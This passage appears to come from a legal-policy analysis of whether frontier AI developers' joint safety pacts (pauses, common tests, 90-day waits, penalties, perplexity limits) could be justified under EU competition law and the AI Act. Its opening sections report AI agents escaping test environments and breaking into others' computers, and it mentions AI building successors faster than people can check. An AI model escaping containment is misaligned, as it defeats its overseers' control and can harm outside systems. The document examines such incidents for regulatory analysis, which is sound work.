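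The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. On 9 October the European Commission held a special meeting of its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts about loss of control, model monitoring and self-improving AI systems. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told the panel that the AI Office's requests covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Five days later Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office had judged these insufficient.

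In November the Commission went back to both companies to ask how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter is published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. The most recent account, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), quotes a spokesperson who confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

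It is disputed whether the AI Act applies when an AI agent escapes from a test. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", and thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting the agent into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays his comments and an unnamed Commission official's reply. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Bloomberg's sources suggested instead that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

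The Act's wording gives some support to each side. Article 55 requires developers to deal with risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use, which would be odd if the Act never covered development. But the exclusion in Article 2(8) is explicit and has no exception for accidents. Scannell's reading seems to fit the text better for a model that never reaches the market. The exclusion has less effect if the developer later releases the model, because the developer must then assess the model's risks and can hardly leave out an incident in which it broke into someone else's computers.

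If Scannell is right, the Act sets no standard for the security of tests, and an agreement on containment could come under the first exception in paragraph 565. If the official is right, the Act penalises an escape that reaches the EU but does not specify how developers must run tests. The threat of a fine may not make up for this. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion risks a fine of at most €1.2 billion. If it has a 2% chance of such an escape in a year, its expected fine is at most €24 million a year, so it would not spend €100 million a year on better containment because of the fine alone.

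However, each developer can secure its own test environments whatever its rivals do, so the gap in the Act does not by itself create a need for an agreement. Other laws also apply. Bot Mutiny notes that a non-profit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, and that the US Federal Trade Commission has demanded documents from both companies. To show that they need a pact on containment, developers would have to explain why fines, lawsuits and their own interest in keeping control of their models do not give them enough incentive to act individually.

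The inquiries could also affect whether a pact is necessary. If the EU courts upheld a decision that the Act covers escapes, the gap that developers could claim a pact fills would shrink. A successful appeal by OpenAI or Anthropic would confirm that the gap exists. Developers who sign a pact before the inquiries and any appeals end would have to guess the outcome.

### Models used only inside a company

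The Act is unclear about whether its duties apply when a developer keeps its most capable model to itself and uses it to write code or design the next model. Recital 97, which explains the law but is not binding, exempts a company's own model if it is used purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But it also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

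A model that writes most of the code for a commercial chatbot is arguably essential to providing a service. That is harder to argue for a model that only runs experiments for a few researchers. The Code goes a little further than the Act's rules on sale, because signatories promise to stop developing or using a model whose risks they find unacceptable. But the Code is a way of complying with the Act, and it cannot impose a legal duty for a model the Act does not cover.

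This gap supports a joint commitment only if the commitment covers internal use. A pact that restricted only release could make matters worse, because a developer that could not sell its new model would have more computing power to run it in-house. The 90-day wait in term (c) covers internal use, but competitors cannot see inside each other's laboratories, so they would need inspectors to make it work.

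The AI Office may be better placed to inspect models. According to Pisonero Hernández, Virkkunen said before the Office's powers took effect that access to models would become mandatory where necessary. A developer could refuse access by arguing that the Act does not cover its internal model, and a court would then have to decide whether it does. An inspection clause in a private agreement would avoid that dispute, although each developer could also invite inspectors without an agreement, as Anthropic has done.

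### The pace of development

Article 55 does not limit how quickly a developer may improve its models. If speed itself is dangerous, it is the part of the problem that regulation most clearly does not address, and an agreement on speed has the strongest case for the first exception in paragraph 565.

The Act does not limit how fast AI is developed, but this is weak evidence that the legislators rejected such a limit. They adopted the Act in 2024, more than two years before the Commission called its experts to a special meeting about AI systems that improve themselves. An authority might still answer that the legislature deliberately left speed to competition, since Article 1 lists support for innovation among the Act's aims and an agreement to innovate more slowly does not fit well with that aim.

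A better objection is that the Act already affects speed indirectly. A developer that has signed the Code must take three months if it needs them to bring a model's risks within its limits, but it can release the model after a week if that is enough. A fixed wait of 90 days delays both models equally, so customers wait longer for the same protection, unless time reveals dangers that tests do not. One tester of GPT-4 found that this can happen.

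The developers would therefore have to identify harm that speed causes and that the Act's tests would miss. They might point to the risk that AI systems will build their own successors faster than people can check them. That risk would support a limit on using new models to help build the next ones, but it would not justify slowing all AI development. A developer could still work on a cheaper or more reliable version of a model it had already tested.

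### Conduct outside the EU

The Act applies to every developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. So it binds the leading American developers, but not a company that sells nothing in Europe. A developer could also release a model in the United States first and bring it to Europe after finishing the paperwork.

A developer usually sells the same underlying model everywhere, so the tests it carries out for Europe also help to protect people elsewhere once it has done them. But safeguards added on top of the model, such as filters for dangerous requests, could differ from one country to another. An agreement between developers could require the same filters worldwide without waiting for dozens of legislatures to act.

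EU competition law would count that benefit only if customers in the EU share in it. They would if the safeguard prevented a pandemic or an attack on the whole internet. A filter that only prevented local fraud in Brazil would hardly help them, so it would be closer to the Commission's cotton example.

The AI Act does not cover a Chinese developer that sells only at home, but neither would a private agreement that the developer had not signed. Amodei leaves this problem mainly to governments. He wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and he welcomed the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. The argument that agreements cross borders more easily than laws holds for the countries where the signatories operate, but not for the rivals that worry them most.

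### Slow enforcement

Bloomberg reported that formal investigations were close 136 days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape. A 90-day wait could have started and finished in that time. The AI Office is also small for its task, with only 40 of its 140 staff working on AI safety when Pisonero Hernández reported on it.

Uuk describes an open letter in which three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to enforce the rules fully. They want the Commission to follow up its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also complain that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, which the EU lacks the capacity to verify.

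Developers could argue that a law does not deliver its full benefit when nobody checks compliance, and that an agreement with its own inspectors would. Paragraph 564 is a serious obstacle to this argument, because under it an agreement is not indispensable to compliance with an existing duty. The second exception in paragraph 565 may still help them. If the developers jointly paid for independent verification, and this brought them all into compliance in three months instead of two years, they could say they were reaching the legal goal faster. That would support the joint verification, but not any limit on what they sell.

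Developers who suspect a rival of breaking the rules also have less restrictive options. 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, which reproduces a Commission notice, describes a tool that companies and individuals can use to report alleged infringements. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. A complaint does not restrict competition, though it may take a long time to get a result.

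A contractual penalty might not be much faster than enforcement under the AI Act. Somebody would have to discover the breach, and the accused developer would probably contest it, since the parties might disagree about whether a model has passed a test. OpenAI and Anthropic would also find it harder to cite slow enforcement as a reason for a private agreement. The AI Office sent them formal requests after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, so fuller disclosure at the start might have saved some of the time.

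### Laws that do not exist yet

Some public alternatives are still only proposals. The case law on realistic alternatives suggests that a measure must be attainable before it can show that an agreement is not indispensable, so the more speculative proposals should be given little weight.

Amodei's November outline for US legislation addresses many of the same issues as the specimen agreement. It has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. A law based on the outline would bind developers that had refused to sign a pact, and it could impose the waiting period that the AI Act lacks. But the outline is one executive's proposal, not a bill before Congress, and developers could not count on getting such a law by asking for it.

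Its prospects have improved somewhat. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said that working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules, although it would take time. The EU is also pursuing an international agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. None of this yet makes a private pact dispensable. But if Congress passed a law requiring a waiting period, developers covered by that law would find it hard to defend the same waiting period in a pact.

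### Talks with a government in the room

Governments can also bring the developers together. In her State of the Union address in September, von der Leyen called for pacing the development of frontier models and promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the United Kingdom and other like-minded countries, as Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reports. She also offered to convene the labs. The offer does not itself make any model safer, but unlike a future statute it is attainable, because the developers need only accept it. Developers that ignored it and signed a pact among themselves would find it harder to argue they had no alternative. If developers took part and the talks failed, they would have the kind of evidence the Commission found persuasive in its washing machine example.

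Amodei made a similar request in Washington in September, suggesting that the government either mediate safety talks between competitors or narrowly permit them. Mediation could restrict competition less than direct negotiation. An official could hear each developer separately, then draft and publish common terms for each to accept or refuse, so the developers would not have to show each other their release plans. But if the official passed those plans between companies, the talks could become an indirect form of the coordination they were meant to replace.

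The nearest thing to a result so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. The voluntary accord provides for controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House is considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Even a binding accord would replace a pact on audits much more readily than a pact on waiting periods, because the accord does not limit speed.

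A government's presence does not protect the companies from EU competition law. In *Ladbroke* (1997), the Court of Justice held that Article 101 TFEU does not apply to conduct that national legislation forces on firms, but does apply where the law leaves them free to decide. Official encouragement may also help little. In *BIDS* (2008), Ireland's main beef processors had planned to cut the industry's capacity by about a quarter after a task force appointed by the agriculture minister called for a smaller industry. The Court still held that the plan had the object of restricting competition, and it left the Irish courts to decide whether the plan qualified for an exemption. Developers who agreed on a slowdown at a meeting in Brussels could be in the same position, unless the EU turned their agreement into law.

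### Whether a law or an agreement is better placed to act

The best argument for regulation is that it binds companies that don't want to take part. Meta refused to sign the Code, but Article 55 still applies to its models. If four developers made a pact, a careless fifth would be free to win the customers they gave up. The four could respond only by breaking their agreement or by pressuring the fifth, which would raise new competition problems.

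Regulators also answer to courts and parliaments. Aidan Gomez's complaint that a few labs would set the limits would apply less to the Code, because about a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society took part in drafting it. A public rule can still favour large developers that can afford lawyers, but smaller companies can challenge it.

Speed is the best argument for an agreement. The experts took about ten months to finish the Code and missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 by more than two months, whereas OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators within a day. Developers can also change a contract when a new kind of danger appears. An older law can be awkward to apply to an accident its drafters did not foresee, as the Act's exclusion of testing shows.

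The comparison makes private agreements look somewhat faster than they may be, however, because the promise on evaluators demanded little of developers. A waiting period could be a far greater burden on each of them, and negotiating what counts as a "much stronger" model might take as long as drafting the Code did. Developers who justify an agreement by its speed should be able to show that it could take effect months before a public rule. They would struggle to show this if they had spent those months lobbying against the rule.

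## Which terms of a joint safety commitment could be indispensable

Developers might jointly fill gaps that the AI Act leaves, but their agreement as a whole and each restriction in it must be reasonably necessary. Most of the five terms in the specimen agreement restrict competition more than their purpose seems to require, though narrower versions of several could meet this test.

### Coordinated pausing

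The specimen agreement resembles a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Felstead describes the scheme in the longer of two papers on US law. Under it, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops work on similar models and publishes no related research. The other developers are told and also stop work on similar models. Work resumes only when the developers have analysed the danger and met certain safety thresholds.

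Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in what commits the developers to pause.

| Version | What commits the developers | Felstead's view under US law | Likely position under Article 101 TFEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure only | Little risk, because there is no agreement | Nothing to exempt, if each developer really decides alone |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with the other developers | Considerable risk of being illegal per se | Needs an exemption |
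| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with the same auditor | Easier to defend, but may still work like a coordinated restraint | Probably needs an exemption if one developer's failure stops another's work |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation | No breach | No breach, if the law leaves developers no choice |

A US court that finds an agreement illegal per se condemns it without weighing its benefits. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that this is awkward for a pause, which needs commitment, notification, verification and consequences for cheating, because these features also prove that the competitors have an agreement. In EU law the same features would also help the developers, because they make the agreement more likely to deliver the safety claimed for it.

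Under Article 101(3) TFEU, developers could also argue that a restriction makes products safer, provided that they can prove it and meet the other conditions. The US Supreme Court rejected such an argument when an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would endanger public safety. The Court called this a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act.

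Under the specimen agreement, a failed test stops only the developer whose model failed, so the agreement is milder in this respect than the coordinated scheme. It would be hard to show that the other developers must stop too. If they can run the same test on their own models within a week, a one-week pause would be enough. A longer pause could be necessary only if the test might miss the danger in their models.

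Hua and Belfield divide their fourteen forms of cooperation into long-term strategies, for when AI is much more advanced, and nearer-term ways to build trust, such as information exchange, mutual monitoring and common standards. One long-term strategy is OpenAI's Assist Clause, a promise to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to human-level general AI before OpenAI does. The 90-day wait is a little like the promise to stop competing, but it is short and mutual.

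Hua and Belfield accept that the Assist Clause could effectively shut a company down, and say the extreme risks of advanced AI can justify that sacrifice. Those risks show how large the clause's benefit might be, but not whether a milder term could achieve it. Felstead notes that OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent. If ending competition were enough to remove most of the danger, it would be hard to call the assistance indispensable.

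### The soft safe harbour

Developers may be able to agree on common tests without needing an exemption. The European Commission considers a sustainability standard unlikely to harm competition appreciably if it meets the six conditions of its "soft safe harbour". Such a standard would normally fall outside Article 101(1) TFEU, so the companies that agreed on it would not have to prove that it was indispensable.

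| Condition | How the specimen agreement compares |
|---|---|
| The procedure is transparent and open to all interested competitors | Fails if the four developers negotiate alone |
| Outsiders have no obligation to comply | Meets it |
| Members may apply higher standards | Meets it if the tests are a minimum |
| Members exchange only the sensitive information that the standard needs | Doubtful, because of the notices of failed tests |
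| Outsiders can adopt the standard later on fair terms | Needs an extra clause |
| The standard causes no significant price rise or loss of quality, or the members have at most 20% of any affected market | Common tests probably meet it; long delays probably do not |

The third condition also lets members bind themselves to the standard, as long as it is a minimum. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Setting a standard for sustainability guidance* (2023) calls this a "step change" for firms that want to pursue sustainability goals through standards. Four frontier developers could therefore commit to running certain tests, not just recommend them to each other.

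Those four would almost certainly have more than 20% of some affected market, so they would have to avoid a significant effect on price or quality. An agreement can do that even if it covers a whole industry. In one of the Commission's hypothetical examples, every breakfast cereal producer agrees to use smaller boxes, and the agreement stays within the safe harbour partly because it slightly lowers costs. For developers with combined costs of €20 billion, tests that cost €60 million a year would add only 0.3%. But a customer who has to use an older model for three months could fairly complain of lower quality.

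The Commission does not treat an agreement to limit output as a sustainability standard, although it accepts standards that phase out a harmful product. It seems to distinguish requirements for the product from limits on how much of it firms may sell. A pass mark for biological weapons risk looks like a product requirement. A fixed waiting period sets no requirement for the model itself, so it probably would not qualify for the safe harbour.

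AI safety may not count as a sustainability objective. The Commission describes sustainable development as meeting today's needs without compromising future generations' ability to meet theirs. Preventing a catastrophe fits that description quite well, but making a coding agent more reliable does not. If a standard falls outside the safe harbour, developers would have to assess it case by case, though it is not presumed unlawful.

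### Common tests

Common tests would make the four developers' models easier to compare and would catch some dangers that a developer's own tests miss. The nearest alternative is a voluntary standard, which an outside body would publish and each developer could choose to use. When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted antitrust experts, one thought a standard-setting organisation might be able to address safety within existing US law. Another warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards.

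A voluntary standard may be enough if outsiders can see who follows it. In another of the European Commission's examples, food manufacturers with 70% of sales agree on recommended fat levels. A national publicity campaign makes it likely that all manufacturers will follow them, although nobody has to. AI developers might also follow a voluntary standard if their customers asked for the results of the common tests.

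In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried a looser arrangement in which each ran its own tests on the other's models. Felstead sees a possible weakness in this exercise because it covered only models the companies had already released. The tests could reveal a danger, but too late to prevent the model's release.

The binding promise is useful only if at least one of the four developers would otherwise skip the tests when in a hurry. Suppose the tests take three weeks, and internal records show that developers drop them whenever a rival is about to launch. A voluntary standard would then fail when the tests were most needed.

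The developers should also remain free to use other tests. Suppose the common tests miss one dangerous capability in ten, and each developer's additional tests catch half of those. The common and additional tests together would then miss one in twenty. A promise to use only the common tests would double the number of dangerous capabilities missed, so it could not be indispensable to safety.

### No release before a model passes

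The ban on releasing a model that has failed a safety test is easier to connect to a benefit than a general slowdown is, because it applies only where there is evidence of danger. But it restricts sales directly. The European Commission accepts that a genuine sustainability aim can cast reasonable doubt on whether an agreement has an anticompetitive object, in which case an authority must examine the agreement's effects. Firms cannot rely on this if they use the aim to disguise a limit on output or innovation.

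A total ban may be broader than necessary. Imagine that a model which failed the biological weapons test would have a 2% chance of helping somebody carry out an attack if anyone could use it, but a 0.1% chance if the developer sold it only to vetted hospitals and banks. Compared with selling only to those customers, a total ban would reduce the risk by only 0.1 percentage points. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview suggests that selling to selected customers is practicable, at least for some models.

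The developers could therefore ban general release but allow any narrower release that an independent evaluator considered safe. They could also limit the ban to dangers that mostly threaten people other than the customer. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra without any agreement when the model performed poorly in alignment tests, which suggests that developers do not need an agreement to withhold models their own customers would find unreliable.

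For the remaining dangers, the nearest alternative is for each developer to set its own limit and have an evaluator check compliance. The evaluator could be Alaga and Schuett's mutual auditor, but without the rule that one developer's failure stops the others. Each developer would promise the auditor not to release its own unsafe models. This restricts competition less than a contract among rivals, though it would still be coordination if the developers agreed on the pass mark.

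The term would be easier to defend if the shared pass mark were stricter than the limits the developers had already set themselves, and if they could show that a developer applying it alone would lose substantial business. Only business lost to competitors because they were still selling equally dangerous models would count, since the developer would lose sales of the failed model under the pact too.

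### The 90-day wait

The wait is meant to give people time to study a much stronger model before its faults can spread to its successor. The wait restricts technical development even when the model has passed every test, so the developers would have to show what the extra time achieves.

The developers could find out whether a shorter wait would be enough by recording when evaluators discover serious faults. Suppose that evaluators find 20 faults in ten new models over 90 days: 14 in the first two weeks, four more by day 45 and two after that. A 45-day wait would have been long enough to find 90% of them. But the last two might be the most dangerous, because subtle faults can take longer to find, so the developers would have to consider how serious the faults were as well as how many there were.

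If the developers had no such data, a shorter wait with a review would be the obvious alternative. They could start with 30 days, let independent evaluators extend the wait for a particular model, and drop the rule after a year unless the evidence supported it. Felstead similarly recommends a narrow exception in US law for pauses that developers agree on through a "transparent, time-limited, and reviewable process" and can link to reducing a risk.

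Human supervision may restrict competition even less. A developer could use the new model immediately, provided that people reviewed its work and it could not change its own training. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring the share of the company's AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it allocates computing power. If a new model wrote a tenth of the research code and people checked all of it, a 90-day ban would prevent little. The case for a ban would be stronger if the model did most of the work and people could check only a small sample.

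The need for a *joint* wait also depends on its length. Anthropic has already adopted 14 days by itself, so the parties to a pact could claim only the benefit of the days after that. If evaluators found hardly anything between day 15 and day 90, the longer wait would bring almost no benefit, however intense the race was.

### Notice of failed tests

When one developer reports a failed test, the other three know to look for the same danger in their own models, and they have more reason to trust that everyone is testing. But they also learn that a competitor's launch will probably be late, and they might respond by delaying a price cut or hurrying to release a model while the competitor is in difficulty.

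The warning can be shared without the commercial information. An independent evaluator could receive the full result and tell the other developers only what they need to protect their models, such as the type of attack that defeated the safeguards. The evaluator would leave out the developer's name, the model and the planned release date. Anthropic already plans to have its outside evaluators report incidents, so this kind of intermediary seems feasible.

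Removing the developer's name gives little protection in a group of four. A developer that knows it did not fail has only three others to consider, and may be able to guess the right one from a cancelled launch. To reveal less, the evaluator could wait until the model was on sale, or combine several months of results. It could report, for example, that two models failed in the last six months, instead of giving immediate notice of each failure.

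Delaying the exchange of information would defeat its purpose if the danger was urgent. If a trick disables the safeguards of every developer's models, all the developers should learn of it within hours. They could agree to share the technical details of such attacks immediately, but to give other test results only to the evaluator. Felstead supports a US exemption for sharing information about the risks of frontier models, based on an existing one for cybersecurity threats. Felstead also notes that even access to a rival's unreleased model might let a company infer commercially sensitive facts.

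The developers would have to explain what a direct notice adds to existing channels. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, already runs a voluntary arrangement for sharing information, though it has published few details. The direct notice is probably not indispensable if developers cannot point to a fault they would have fixed sooner if they had known whose model failed.

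### The financial penalty

A penalty restricts competition only by enforcing the developers' promises, so it cannot be indispensable unless those promises are. If developers agree to an unnecessary wait before releasing a model, a fine for releasing it early would only make that restriction more effective. Even if a promise is justified, the penalty must improve compliance beyond what the developers could achieve without it.

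Publicity is the mildest alternative. An evaluator could announce that a developer had broken its promise, and the developer might lose customers and staff. The developers could also create a safety label. According to the European Commission, a firm that stops meeting a label's requirements in principle loses the right to use it, which can be a serious punishment if customers look for the label. The agreement could also release the other developers from their promises once one of them cheats.

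These alternatives are probably enough in a stag hunt, but perhaps not in a prisoner's dilemma, where cheating is profitable even when everybody else is careful. The developers would have to estimate that profit. Suppose releasing a failed model early brings in an extra €300 million, the evaluator detects 80% of breaches, and bad publicity after detection costs €100 million. The expected cost of the publicity is €80 million, which leaves an expected profit of €220 million. Since only detected breaches are fined, the fine has to be more than €275 million to remove that profit.

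Better detection would allow a smaller fine. If the evaluator caught every breach, a little over €200 million would be enough. A fine of €2 billion would then be far larger than necessary, and could deter developers from a release even when a disputed test result was probably wrong.

The developers should not receive the fines. If they did, each would profit from accusing a rival, and a payment between competitors could hide a deal to share profits. The money could go to independent safety research, and an arbitrator could decide whether a breach had occurred. The fines should apply only to breaches of the agreement, so a developer should not be fined for reporting a failed test and withholding the model, since that is what it promised to do.

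### Limits on capability

A more ambitious agreement could limit how capable models may become. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want developers to agree on such limits, with safeguards required before each step up. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

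A model predicts text by giving a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. If it gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually come next, its loss is

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*,

and its perplexity is *e* to the power *L*. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one tenth has a loss of 2.30 and a perplexity of 10. If it improves to one eighth, the loss falls to 2.08 and the perplexity to 8. A limit on capability would therefore be a floor, below which a model's perplexity may not fall.

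Developers measure a model's loss, or prediction error, after pre-training, the stage in which the model learns from huge amounts of text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), the Anthropic scientist Jared Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks in using it to set a limit. Loss misses much of what makes models capable, it is easy to game, and limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. A developer could stay within the limit and still build a far more capable model.

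Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides some evidence of how much a perplexity limit would miss. Among downloadable models with the same perplexity after pre-training, scores on a general capability index rose 52% as fast as they did among the leading downloadable models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the index would normally rise by 20 points, it would still rise by about 10 under a perplexity limit, and perhaps by as many as 15.

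Ivanov treats a halving of the pace as the most that a limit could achieve, and is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models. A halving would be a large benefit, but developers that could no longer gain from better pre-training would presumably spend more on the other methods. The limit might then slow progress by much less than half while still restricting one kind of research completely.

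The European Commission requires claimed benefits to be "objective, concrete and verifiable". A perplexity limit is objective in that anyone can calculate a model's perplexity, provided they use the same text and allow for how each model divides it up. But the developers would have to verify that the limit reduces danger. If two models with the same perplexity can differ greatly in their ability to run a cyberattack, the limit does not reliably deliver the benefit that is supposed to justify it.

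Several measurements would be harder to game than one, and Pachocki's proposal does include others. A developer could also test directly for dangerous capabilities instead of general capability. That would usually be less restrictive, because a company could still build a model that excelled at chemistry homework but couldn't help anyone make nerve gas, if it could separate the two abilities. A general limit might be indispensable against dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for, but the developers would have to show that the limit tracked those dangers better than chance.

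As Kaplan describes Pachocki's version, each developer would adopt the common limits individually and not cross one until it had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. If a developer could go ahead as soon as it reached the milestone itself, it would have a reason to do better safety research than its rivals. A rule that made everyone wait for the slowest developer would remove that reason. Letting each developer go ahead separately restricts competition less and may well produce more safety.

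Publishing perplexity reveals competitively sensitive information. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki's admission that it gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". An evaluator could instead keep the figures confidential and confirm only whether each developer was within the limit. Publication might still help outside researchers, but the developers would not need it to check on one another.

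### Developers who do not sign

Even well-drafted terms may achieve little if important developers do not join. An agreement among four frontier developers could not match the near-complete coverage of the washing machine agreement. Meta has rejected an industry-wide slowdown, European companies are suspicious of one, and Chinese developers may have no reason to join.

Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen (2026), in *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown*, reported European objections for Reuters. The French developer Mistral accused some established companies of using the moment "to consolidate their market position". Roland Lescure, the French finance minister, said the leaders wanted everyone behind them to slow down so they could stay in first place. Daniel Abbou, who heads Germany's AI industry association, called the debate irrelevant for European firms, which first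 had to catch up.

Lescure's objection applies better to a law than to the specimen agreement, which would slow only the companies that signed it. If Mistral did not sign, it could use the 90 days to catch up. But a private rule can affect other companies too if customers or governments require it. Ben Brooks of the German developer Black Forest Labs warned that "arbitrary thresholds" would discourage open innovation near the frontier. Kristian Kersting, a professor at the Technical University of Darmstadt, objected to large companies deciding what is dangerous and choosing the inspectors. Opening the standard to all developers and appointing the evaluator independently would address part of his objection.

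Signatories could not solve the problem by forcing others to join. If companies agree to put direct pressure on competitors to stop selling products that do not meet a standard, the European Commission treats the agreement as a restriction by object. The four developers could invite Mistral to adopt their tests, but they could not agree to push it out of the market if it refused.

How much developers outside the agreement matter depends on the danger. For accidents, a partial agreement still helps. Suppose each of six developers has a 1% chance of a serious accident in a year, so the chance of at least one accident is 5.9%. If four of them sign an agreement and halve their own risk, that chance falls to 3.9%. If all six did so, it would fall to 3.0%, so the partial agreement achieves about two thirds of the full benefit. If customers moved to the two outsiders and the extra use raised each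 one's risk to 1.5%, the chance of at least one accident would be 4.9%, and the partial agreement would achieve only a third of the full benefit.

How well a joint delay protects against deliberate misuse depends on how long the most capable developer outside the agreement takes to match the signatories. Market share is a poor guide, because a terrorist can choose the least guarded model. A 90-day delay keeps a capability off the market for the full 90 days if that developer is six months behind, but for only a month if it is one month behind.

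The same reasoning applies to the wait before developers use a new model to help build the next one, except that the losses can accumulate. Amodei thinks US developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If each wait set the signatories back by its full length and did not slow anyone else, three waits of 90 days would use up a nine-month lead. The lead would probably last longer, because work would continue with older models and rivals might also slow down a little. The developers would still have to show that they could keep up the wait for more than one or two generations of models.

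Wider coverage makes a pact more effective but, as in the washing machine market, also more harmful to competition. Conventus Law sees the same tension in the safe harbour's 20% limit, because broad industry agreements bring larger sustainability benefits but will usually exceed it. If a developer such as Meta stayed outside the pact, it would be easier for the four developers to show that competition remained but harder to show that their pact worked.

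Different developers could therefore agree to different terms. Clement Delangue, who runs the French-American company Hugging Face, thinks it is time to accelerate, but Loeve and colleagues report that he supports independent evaluators inside AI companies. Mistral has signed the EU's Code of Practice, so it has already accepted some safety testing. Most developers might accept common tests and evaluators even if only a few would agree to wait.

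For terms that need wide participation, the developers could agree that a restriction takes effect only when enough of the leading companies have joined. They could also include an exception, like the one in OpenAI's framework, that ends the restriction if an outsider releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. A restriction that no longer keeps the dangerous capability from anyone would be very hard to defend as indispensable.
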